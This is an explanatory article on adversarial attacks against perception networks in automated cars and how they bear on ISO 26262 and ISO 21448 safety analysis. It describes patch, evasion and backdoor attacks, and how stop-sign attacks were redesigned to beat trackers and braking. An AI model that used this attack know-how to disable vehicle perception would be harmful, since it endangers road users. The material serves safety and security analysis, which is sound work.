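# Adversarial attacks on deep learning in safety-critical systems and their effect on system safety analysis

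## Basic terms of functional safety and adversarial machine learning

An adversarial attack on a deep learning system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong outputs. The usual target is a deep neural network (DNN), a layered model whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on, and the last layer's output is the network's prediction, such as which parts of an image show a pedestrian and which show road. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now use DNNs in functions on which people's safety depends, so two fields with separate vocabularies study these attacks. Security researchers study how an attacker can make the network err, while safety engineers study how the error affects people in and around the machine and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

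One example can illustrate the basic terms of both functional safety and adversarial machine learning. An automated car approaches a junction with a stop sign, and its camera feeds a DNN that detects traffic signs. Someone has fixed a printed pattern near the sign, and when the pattern is in view, the network does not detect the sign. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch (2024) use nearly the same case in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* and say only that the vehicle "may not stop". The car may still stop because a stored map shows the sign, a queue ahead has already slowed the car, or a driver brakes.

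### From the camera to the brakes

Most automated vehicles drive using a chain of modules. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception, which relies largely on DNNs, identifies objects and road features in the recordings. Tracking follows each object over time, and fusion combines data from several sensors. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into commands to the steering, the motor and the brakes.

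*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a localization module, which estimates the vehicle's position and heading. It also describes end-to-end designs, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. Such a design may have no intermediate output, such as "stop sign", for an engineer to inspect or another module to check.

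In the stop-sign example, the error arises in perception, but the danger appears only when the car fails to brake. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of attack. A model-level attack exploits a weakness of the deep learning model in isolation, for example by making it miss a sign in a test image. A system-level attack manipulates the vehicle's environment to cause a *system-level failure*, a departure of the vehicle's behaviour from its functional or safety requirements, such as crossing the stop line without stopping. An *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack has its stated effect, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers measured that effect at the model or system level.

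### Hazard, risk and integrity level

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a system's control functions working correctly, including when parts of the system fail. For road vehicles, its vocabulary comes mostly from ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces the main definitions. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to people's health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, though in the series the term covers only sources arising from a system's malfunctioning behaviour. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

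In this vocabulary, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. The companion standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains unreasonable as "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The threshold is therefore a social judgement that measurements on the car cannot settle alone.

The hazard in the example is that the car enters the junction without stopping. How bad this is depends on where and when it happens, so engineers pair the hazard with an operating situation and call the pair a *hazardous event*. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights failing at night on a winding country road. For the stop-sign car, entering an empty junction and entering one while a cyclist is crossing are two hazardous events that involve the same hazard.

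*Hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA) is the method by which engineers identify and classify hazardous events and derive from them the top-level safety requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places it in the concept phase, alongside the definition of the system under study and the first functional safety concept. As Kugler Maag explains, the analyst rates each event on three criteria:

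- *Severity* grades the possible injury, from S0 to S3.
- *Exposure* grades how often the operating situation arises. For the example this means how often cars meet stop signs with cross traffic present, and the reliability of the sign detector plays no part in it.
- *Controllability* grades whether someone can still manage the situation and avert injury.

Controllability depends on the degree of automation. On the scale that ISO 21448 adopts, the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road and take over when the system errs. At Level 4, the system handles its own fallback, so the person on board may not be watching the road.

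The three ratings together determine the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The level determines which requirements and safety measures the maker must apply, but does not measure any property of the finished car. Events that need only ordinary quality management receive the label QM, which is not an ASIL.

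The demand applies to a *safety goal*, a top-level safety requirement for the whole vehicle that results from the HARA. In the example, the goal might be that the car shall not enter a junction with a stop sign without first stopping. The goal does not mention cameras or networks, and engineers derive the requirements for those parts from it later. A safety goal can address several hazards, and some hazards require more than one goal.

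A manufacturer can sometimes meet a demanding ASIL with redundant elements that each have a lower ASIL. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition and permits it only where the elements are sufficiently independent. The danger is a *common cause failure*, in which a single event or root cause makes two or more elements fail. In one of the standard's examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the comparison does not detect the fault. Two cameras that feed the same sign detector and face the same printed adversarial pattern can have a similar problem, even though neither camera has failed.

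Finally, the maker has to justify the result with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence from development, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ISO 26262 definition covers only functional safety, but a note to it allows the argument to extend to safety issues that the ISO 26262 series does not cover, as it must for a car that relies on a DNN.

### Wrong without a fault

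ISO 26262 covers two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* occurs at an unpredictable time in a physical part, as when a memory cell flips or a solder joint cracks. A *systematic failure* results from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture and recurs whenever the same conditions do, as when one programmer works in metres and another in feet. In both cases, the system departs from what its designers intended. ISO 21448 states that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". Part 3 of ISO 26262 likewise does not cover a system's nominal performance, which is how well it does its job when nothing has failed.

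A DNN does not fit this picture because of how developers obtain it. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt et al., 2020) points out that nobody can specify every way a pedestrian may look, which is why developers use a learned model. They collect a dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is, for instance, a camera image and yᵢ is its correct label. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its estimate of p(Y | X = x), the probability of each possible label given the image x, fits those pairs well. The network learns correlations between pixels and labels this way, but gains no causal knowledge of what a stop sign is for.

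The estimate is good where the dataset represents the world well and may be poor elsewhere. When it is poor for an image, the network gives a wrong answer even though the processor computes correctly, the code has no bugs, and the training went as planned. Willers and colleagues therefore hold that a detector's failure to report an existing object lies outside the scope of ISO 26262.

Such a weakness could also be classed as a systematic fault, since it is introduced during development and recurs under the same conditions. ISO 21448 acknowledges this reading but keeps the categories separate because the measures that help against these weaknesses differ from those in ISO 26262 and complement them. The distinction is reasonable, though it is a convention based more on methods than on causes.

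DNNs can also fail because of conventional hardware and software faults. A flipped bit can corrupt a stored parameter, and a programming error can scramble the image before the network receives it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover weaknesses in AI systems that work as built. Its abstract lists three sources of risk from AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

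### The SOTIF chain

ISO 21448 deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate even though nothing is broken. It uses the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Typical causes of such behaviour are an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm. The standard specifically mentions machine learning as a technology to which these causes apply.

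The standard's model of cause and effect starts with a *triggering condition* and leads to the behaviour of the vehicle. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates the system's reaction. In the example, it is the printed pattern in the camera's view as the car approaches. Low sun or snow on the sign could also be triggering conditions, and several conditions can build up gradually.

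The triggering condition activates a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness already present in the system. The weakness may be in the specification, as when the developers overlooked an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. The sign detector has a performance weakness, which Abrecht and colleagues attribute to the brittleness of DNNs, their tendency to change their output when the image changes in ways that should not matter. They call brittleness a *safety concern*, meaning a source of functional insufficiencies.

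Once active, the weakness produces an *output insufficiency*, a wrong or inadequate output from a single component. For example, the detector's list of objects contains no stop sign. In the Bosch example, the network misses the sign "systematically", which matters because a planner that receives many images a second is not necessarily affected by one bad image among good ones.

The last link is *hazardous behaviour*, which is behaviour of the vehicle as a whole, such as crossing a stop line without stopping. It leads to harm only if the situation allows it to injure someone and nobody regains control in time. ISO 21448 treats both conditions as contributing factors and the hazard as the source of the harm.

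The chain can break at any point. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that misclassifies a new kind of sign requiring a stop as another sign that also requires one, so the car still stops despite the wrong output. Willers and colleagues describe a car with automated emergency braking that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead. The car needs a full minute to cover that distance, so the miss will very probably have no effect on safety, yet common performance metrics count it the same as a miss directly in front of the car.

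A system's architecture determines whether a weakness in one element is enough to cause hazardous behaviour. A weakness that leads directly to hazardous behaviour is a *single-point functional insufficiency*. One that does so only in conjunction with weaknesses in other elements is a *multiple-point functional insufficiency*. A car that relies on its camera alone to detect stop signs has the first kind. If the car also consults a map, a missed sign leads to hazardous behaviour only when the map is also wrong or missing.

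Human involvement adds further conditions for harm. ISO 21448 gives the example of a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory, the driver is inattentive, and a second triggering condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention in time.

The standard also calls a condition a *potential triggering condition* when nobody has yet established that it can initiate the reaction. The term fairly describes a pattern that has caused errors in a network on a laboratory computer but has never been tested on a complete vehicle. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so an analyst who treats a deliberate attack as a triggering condition is applying the standard's causal model outside its scope.

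### Terms for attacks and attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning whose terms are close to common usage. An *adversarial input*, which NIST calls an "adversarial example", is an input that someone has deliberately altered, digitally or in the physical scene, so that a DNN gives a wrong output. An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern in the scene that acts as an adversarial input. Many digital alterations are too faint for a person to notice, while a patch is in plain view but looks like a sticker or graffiti.

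An *evasion* attack presents adversarial inputs to a trained model in use. A *poisoning* attack interferes with training by inserting or changing training data or by altering the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons the training so that the network responds to a chosen pattern, and later places that pattern in the input. A backdoor pattern on a stop sign could look just like an adversarial patch, but the backdoor attack requires access to the developer's data in addition to the access to the street that both attacks need.

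In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers white-box assumptions very strong but defends their use for worst-case testing, and it describes black-box attacks as the most practical. A successful white-box attack therefore shows a safety engineer what could happen but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

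A *threat model* records such assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker at the junction wants the network to miss the sign, which NIST classifies as an *integrity violation*, as opposed to a breakdown of the service or a leak of private data. The attacker can print and put up a pattern but has no access to the car's electronics. How much the attacker knows about the network is still unspecified, and an analyst has to state it. Willers and colleagues find patches of special interest because they require little access. Adding noise to the raw data inside a vehicle requires breaking into that vehicle, whereas a patch changes the surroundings and so scales considerably better.

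*Threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA) is the security counterpart of HARA and is part of the standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. According to *TARA (Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment)* by the software vendor itemis, it identifies the vehicle parts and data worth protecting (assets), how an attacker could reach them, how severe the resulting damage would be, and how the manufacturer will respond to each risk. For the stop-sign car, a HARA would start from the failure to stop and the people it endangers, while a TARA could start from the sign detector's output as an asset and record the patch as one way to attack it.

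## How an adversarial input changes a network's output

The attacker computes the printed pattern near the stop sign by searching for a change to the camera image that makes the network's output as wrong as possible. Developers use a similar search to train the network, but they adjust its parameters to reduce the error.

### The attack as an optimisation

Developers train a network by minimising a *loss*, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's output for an image x departs from the correct label y. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters. Training changes θ and leaves the images alone. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change d to the image:

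maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel value, and the limit e keeps it small. For a patch, the limit applies to the area, so the pattern may change the pixels it covers as much as printing allows, but no others. An attacker who wants a particular error, such as making the network read a different speed limit as 30 km/h, minimises the loss for that wrong label instead.

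Training a network requires the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The same computation can give the rate for each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used these pixel rates in a single-step attack that shifts every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss. For images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they set e to 0.25, which leaves the digits legible to people. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

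### Why resistance to noise says little about attacks

A linear example shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. The weights are all either 0.01 or -0.01, and the score for one image is 0.5. The attacker can change every pixel value by 0.01.

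Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the attacker chooses the direction of every change to lower the score, it falls by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0 to −0.5, and the detector no longer reports the sign. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Random noise would have to be about 50 times stronger to produce a typical shift of 0.5, whereas the attacker needs only half of the permitted change.

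If an attacker changes each of n inputs by e, and every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score generally shifts by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size shift it by roughly e × m × √n. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 for a million, so it grows with resolution.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n relation also holds for nonlinear classifiers, such as real networks, if the decision boundary curves little enough. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all images where the network's answer changes. Their estimates closely matched measurements on the image networks of the time. They also showed that an attacker who can vary the image in only 1% of the possible directions, chosen at random, needs a change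 only about ten times as large as the smallest one that would work with full control. This figure does not apply directly to a patch, which covers a fixed set of pixels, but it helps explain why control over a small part of the input can be enough.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) examines why the same classifier can withstand large random changes to its input yet fail under small adversarial ones. It attributes this to the margin between typical images and the decision boundary, which is wide enough that random noise rarely crosses it but narrow enough for a small, directed change to cross. A noise test can therefore expose a network with almost no margin, but passing the test is little evidence that a network resists attack.

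Training on noise helps just as little. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to every pixel during training. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with the other, compared with 89.4% without noise.

### Competing explanations of the weakness

The arithmetic does not explain why trained networks respond to such changes, and researchers still disagree about the reason. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the response to linearity. They argued that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small changes add up in a deep network much as they do in the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing a network's exact response along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The response was less linear in that direction than in random ones, which contradicts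 the strict form of the explanation. The √n advantage can still hold, because it requires only a gently curving boundary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to patterns in the training data. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. For an image x with label y, either +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Many useful features are not robust. These patterns predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and a small change to the image reverses them. The network uses them because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

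In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images classified unaltered, correctly labelled test images well, so the small alterations must have contained real information about the classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this explanation to the kind of data that medical devices process.

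Fragile features are probably not the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for others, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

Another candidate explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large false signal in another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in very small models and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. In a real image network, they could show only the reverse link, that versions trained to resist attacks had less superposition by an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts.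 A network trained to resist attacks drops its fragile features, so it has fewer features to pack together.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation based on the number of dimensions, or independent directions, in which the images of a class vary. For small colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, the paper estimates that natural images of one class vary in about 10 to 20 dimensions. The images that a standard network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060, so they fill almost the whole space and nearly any image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, which fits the explanation but does not show that lower dimensionality causes robustness.

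According to all of these explanations, the weakness arises from ordinary training on ordinary data, so high test accuracy is not evidence that a network lacks it.

### From the image file to the street

An attacker who puts up a printed pattern controls only its surface, whereas one who edits an image file controls every pixel. A car's camera records the pattern from changing distances and angles and in varying light, and the printer may already have altered the colours. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) adds that the background behind an object changes with the viewpoint. A change computed for a single image often loses its effect under these conditions. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, recall that some researchers therefore dismissed physical attacks as infeasible.

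Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame the problem by including the changing conditions in the optimisation. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise, drawn at random from a range of conditions T. The attacker then maximises the average loss over that range:

maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + d), y) over t in T, with a limit on the average visible change

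*Expectation over transformation* is a method for finding a pattern that causes misclassification in most views of an object, even if it isn't the best pattern for any single view. Athalye and colleagues used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a network would classify it as a rifle, then photographed the turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in 2. The method was less reliable for a printed baseball with "espresso" as the chosen label, which the network classified as espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

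An attack that must work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the input, so physical patterns tend to be visible. However, Morgulis and colleagues found that grey patterns on speed limit signs could pass for wear or sun damage.

A pattern may also fail in street conditions outside the range the attacker modelled. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras. In simulation, it worked almost every time at camera angles of up to 60°. It worked in only about 57% of frames from almost directly overhead, because the wearer's head and upper body partly covered it.

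An attack's success rate should be compared with the failure rate without the attack. In weather tests on a simulated clear night, the failure rate was 31% without an adversarial pattern and 79% with the most effective one, so the pattern accounted for only the 48-percentage-point increase.

### Transfer between models

Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters, which carmakers do not normally publish. Of the 21 system-level attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed, only four required no inside knowledge of the model. An attacker without this knowledge can still compute a pattern on a substitute network, called a *surrogate*, and hope that it also works on the target. A pattern that works on both is said to *transfer*.

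According to the fragile-features account, attacks transfer because networks trained independently for the same task are likely to learn similar fragile features. Transfer is more likely when networks share a *backbone*, the part that extracts general visual features. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks carried over between networks with similar backbones even when one network detected objects and the other traced their outlines.

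An adversarial pattern computed on one object detector can also fool another, but the success rate varies widely. Huang and colleagues compared several detectors, including the fast and widely used YOLO family and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. In another comparison in the same work, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79% of cases, so using a detector from a different family does not reliably prevent transfer.

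Newer detectors resist most older patterns, but a new pattern can still make some of them miss many pedestrians. Huang and colleagues measured the *recall* of small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which is the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. Most earlier patterns left recall at 92% or higher. Their own pattern, computed on the much older YOLOv2, reduced recall to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92% of pedestrians.

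Other work from 2026 confirms that current detectors remain vulnerable, though to varying degrees:

- *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) used patches that nobody had optimised for the detectors under test. On Faster R-CNN, a patch alone lowered mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, only from 36.9 to 33.6. A patch combined with natural noise lowered it to 20.9, and lowered YOLOv11's score from 45.7 to 25.5. Some of that loss would come from the noise alone.
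- *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) needed only the scores that a detector returns. It reports strong effects on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which are convolutional networks that apply small filters across the image, and substantial effects on a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to one another through a mechanism called attention.
- *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. It therefore presents an attack on the attention mechanism itself, so poor transfer should not be mistaken for immunity.
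- *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a 3D object that deceives a camera detector and a detector that fuses several sensors at the same time. It still deceived both in 53.7% of cases when the researchers replaced the camera detector with one for which they had not optimised the object, and in 66.2% when they replaced the fusion detector.

These figures are hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which surveys more than a hundred transfer attacks, found no standard way of evaluating them.

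Transfer matters most for closed commercial systems, where an attacker can see little more than the final output. In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues computed adversarial speed limit signs on a classifier they had trained, and the signs fooled a production car's sign recognition in drive-by tests. Published attacks mostly failed in a broader test on four car models from leading brands, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications.

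Yet some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, including one with an originally reported transfer rate below 20%. Published transfer rates can therefore be too high or too low for a given car. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the overall gap to commercial systems keeping detected signs in memory, which is a property of the system around the network. Keeping a network secret makes an attack less likely to work, but an analyst cannot infer from secrecy alone how much less likely it is to work on a particular car.

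### Classifying the wrong outputs

A safety analyst needs to know what form the output insufficiency takes, because a car's planner reacts differently when the network misses a sign than when it detects one that doesn't exist. The analyst cannot determine from a loss value what the rest of the car will receive. Most of the examples below come from attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues review. The clothing example comes from Huang and colleagues, and the digits come from Goodfellow and colleagues.

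| Output insufficiency | What the network delivers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing for an object that is present | A 3D-printed traffic cone that both camera and lidar perception fail to detect |
| Invented object | An object that is not there | A pedestrian projected onto the road as an image |
| Wrong class | A real object with the wrong label | A laser stripe in the camera image that changes the apparent colour of a traffic light |
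| Wrong position | A real object in the wrong place | A patch on the back of a truck that makes it seem farther away |
| Unstable output | Results that change from frame to frame | A clothing pattern that makes detections of a pedestrian flicker |
| False confidence | A probability that does not match the chance of being right | Misread digits with an average confidence of 97.6% |
| Delayed output | A result that arrives too late | Invented objects that slow down detection and tracking |

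For end-to-end designs, the analyst looks instead for wrong control outputs, such as the incorrect steering angle that a patterned billboard caused in one attack.

When a network's output is unstable, the length of each run of wrong frames matters as well as their overall share. One pattern might hide a pedestrian in every second frame, and another for 20 consecutive frames out of 40. Both succeed in 50% of frames, but a tracker can bridge the short gaps more easily than the long one. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to produce long gaps. In simulated video, YOLOv2's longest run of consecutive misses was typically about 11 frames and reached about 29, whereas an earlier pattern caused only brief flicker.

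A network's confidence can be too high or too low. Willers and colleagues point out that networks with a common type of activation function can assign arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from their training data, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs may miss these errors. An attack can also lower confidence. In tests with real clothing and a real camera, the pattern by Huang and colleagues reduced average confidence from 84% to 39%. Detectors usually discard detections below a set confidence threshold, so this reduction can cause them to miss an object.

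Delay differs from the other insufficiencies because the output may still be correct. Extra false objects slow the tracker by giving it more work, and an accurate position for a real pedestrian is less useful if it arrives after the car should have braked.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning changes the parameters θ rather than the input. In a backdoor attack, the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, so tests without the trigger are unlikely to reveal the problem. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe one attack in which a trigger on a billboard made a driving network steer right and leave the road. In another, the trigger was a combination of the speed and position of the attacker's own car, so there was no printed pattern to find. An attacker with the necessary access, perhaps through an insider, does not need to search for an existing weakness or rely on transfer,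 because the network was trained to respond to the trigger.

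## How a wrong output becomes a hazardous action, or does not

As an automated car approaches a stop sign, its detector may find the sign in some images and miss it in others. The modules after perception combine these results over time before the car brakes. Whether a wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour therefore depends on how long the error lasts and how far the car is from the junction when it occurs.

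### From the object list to the brakes

A tracker typically opens a *track*, its record of one object, once the detector has reported the object in H consecutive images. It deletes the track after R consecutive images without a report, and in the meantime it estimates the object's position from earlier reports. If R is 6, an adversarial pattern might hide an already tracked sign in five images, fail in the next, and hide the sign in five more. The attack succeeds in 10 of 11 images, but the sign stays on the list that the planner receives.

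The planner takes the tracks as input. For a stop sign ahead, it plans to slow the vehicle to a stop at the line. For moving objects, a prediction module first estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, so an error in a tracked position can grow into a larger error in the forecast.

The car's stopping distance determines how late the tracker can pick up the sign and still let the car stop at the line. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is its deceleration under full braking, assumed constant. If the tracker picks up the sign before the car is that close to the line, the car can stop in time, and later missed detections matter only if they make the tracker drop the sign. If the tracker picks up the sign any later, the car will cross the line even under full braking.

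A *closed-loop test* can show whether a wrong output leads to a hazardous action, because the system's own actions change what its sensors receive next. For example, a car that starts to brake approaches a sign more slowly and takes more images of it. A count of the images the system gets wrong does not capture these effects.

### Five stop-sign attacks and no missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) were the first to run published stop-sign attacks through a closed-loop driving system. Until then, researchers had judged object-hiding attacks by the share of images in which the detector missed the object.

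The researchers tested five attack-detector pairs, using three published attacks against YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They printed full-size altered signs, set them up beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted sign detections to match these rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting from different starting positions.

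The attacks succeeded at the DNN level in 5.2% to 71.2% of images but caused no stop-sign violations at the system level.

The braking distance explains why. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 m to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 53.1% of images overall, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of images from 15 to 20 m away. Apollo's tracker uses H = 4 and R = 6, as in the example above. If each image is an independent trial, the chance of missing the sign in six given images in a row is 0.096⁶, which is less than one in a million. The tracker was therefore following the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could stop.

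The averages also overstate the attacks' effect on the detectors, because they include distances at which the sign is too small to detect even without an attack. The 71.2% figure comes from YOLOv2, which never detected the unaltered sign from more than 20 m away. Without the attack, it missed the sign 66.4% of the time on average over the same nine ranges, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

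The simulation may still understate the danger, because it decided independently for each image whether the attack worked. A real pattern probably tends to work or fail over a stretch of neighbouring images, and long runs of misses cause the tracker to delete a track. Ten runs without a violation are also statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

The result also depends on firm braking. At 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 36 m to stop from 35 mph. With this gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's (Autoware is another open driving system). Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, since even with no attack the detector found the sign in only about a quarter of images taken from 35 to 40 m away.

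With pedestrians, by contrast, a published adversarial T-shirt, used without modification, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The rate ranged from zero at 25 mph with YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 to 100% at 30 and 35 mph with YOLOv2. The finding that attacks on the detector had no effect on the car therefore applies to stop signs under firm braking, and an analyst should not extend it to other objects.

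### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to take the rest of the car into account. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns equally for all apparent sign sizes, but a car approaching at constant speed takes more images of the sign when it is distant and looks small than when it is near.

A sign of width L at distance D has apparent size s = fL/D in a camera with focal length f. If the car travels at speed v and the camera takes η images per second, the car gets v/η closer to the sign between images. The camera therefore takes ηLf/(vs²) images per unit of apparent size. The redesigned attack samples sizes with probability proportional to 1/s², so that the sizes in its training images match those the camera will record.

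It also concentrates on the distances at which detecting the sign determines whether the car stops. These range from the braking distance, since any closer detection comes too late, to roughly where the detector first detects the unaltered sign. The narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a purely simulated comparison on YOLOv2, a pattern optimised for small apparent sizes hid the sign in 81.1% of images from 15 to 20 m, compared with 1.0% for a pattern optimised for the full range of sizes.

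| Detector | DNN-level success, original attack | DNN-level success, redesigned attack | Stop-sign violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The original attacks caused no violations in any of these settings, so the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The changed sampling alone raised it by about 20 points, and the restricted range alone by about 28. The 10% figure for YOLOv5 also required smoothing the pattern. The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes crossed the line without an attack, such as 30 and 35 mph with YOLOv2.

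The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in a smaller share of images than the original attack on YOLOv2 (62.3% against 71.2%). But at 35 mph it made the car cross the line in all ten runs, while the original attack on YOLOv2 never did. It succeeded because it hid the sign in about 98% of images between 20 and 35 m, just before the last point where the car could have stopped. The same redesign raised the adversarial T-shirt's collision rate from 47% to 82%.

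These attacks assume full knowledge of the detector, and the simulation may not match a real car. The main lesson for a safety analyst is that a system may withstand an attack designed against its detector alone but still fail against one that also accounts for its tracker and brakes.

### Commercial cars that store signs

Production cars can add another stage between detection and action, which may help explain why 28 of 30 attack combinations failed in the test of four commercial cars described earlier. Wang and colleagues drove each car past the altered signs three times per combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, so the test measured the whole sign-recognition system but not whether a car would brake.

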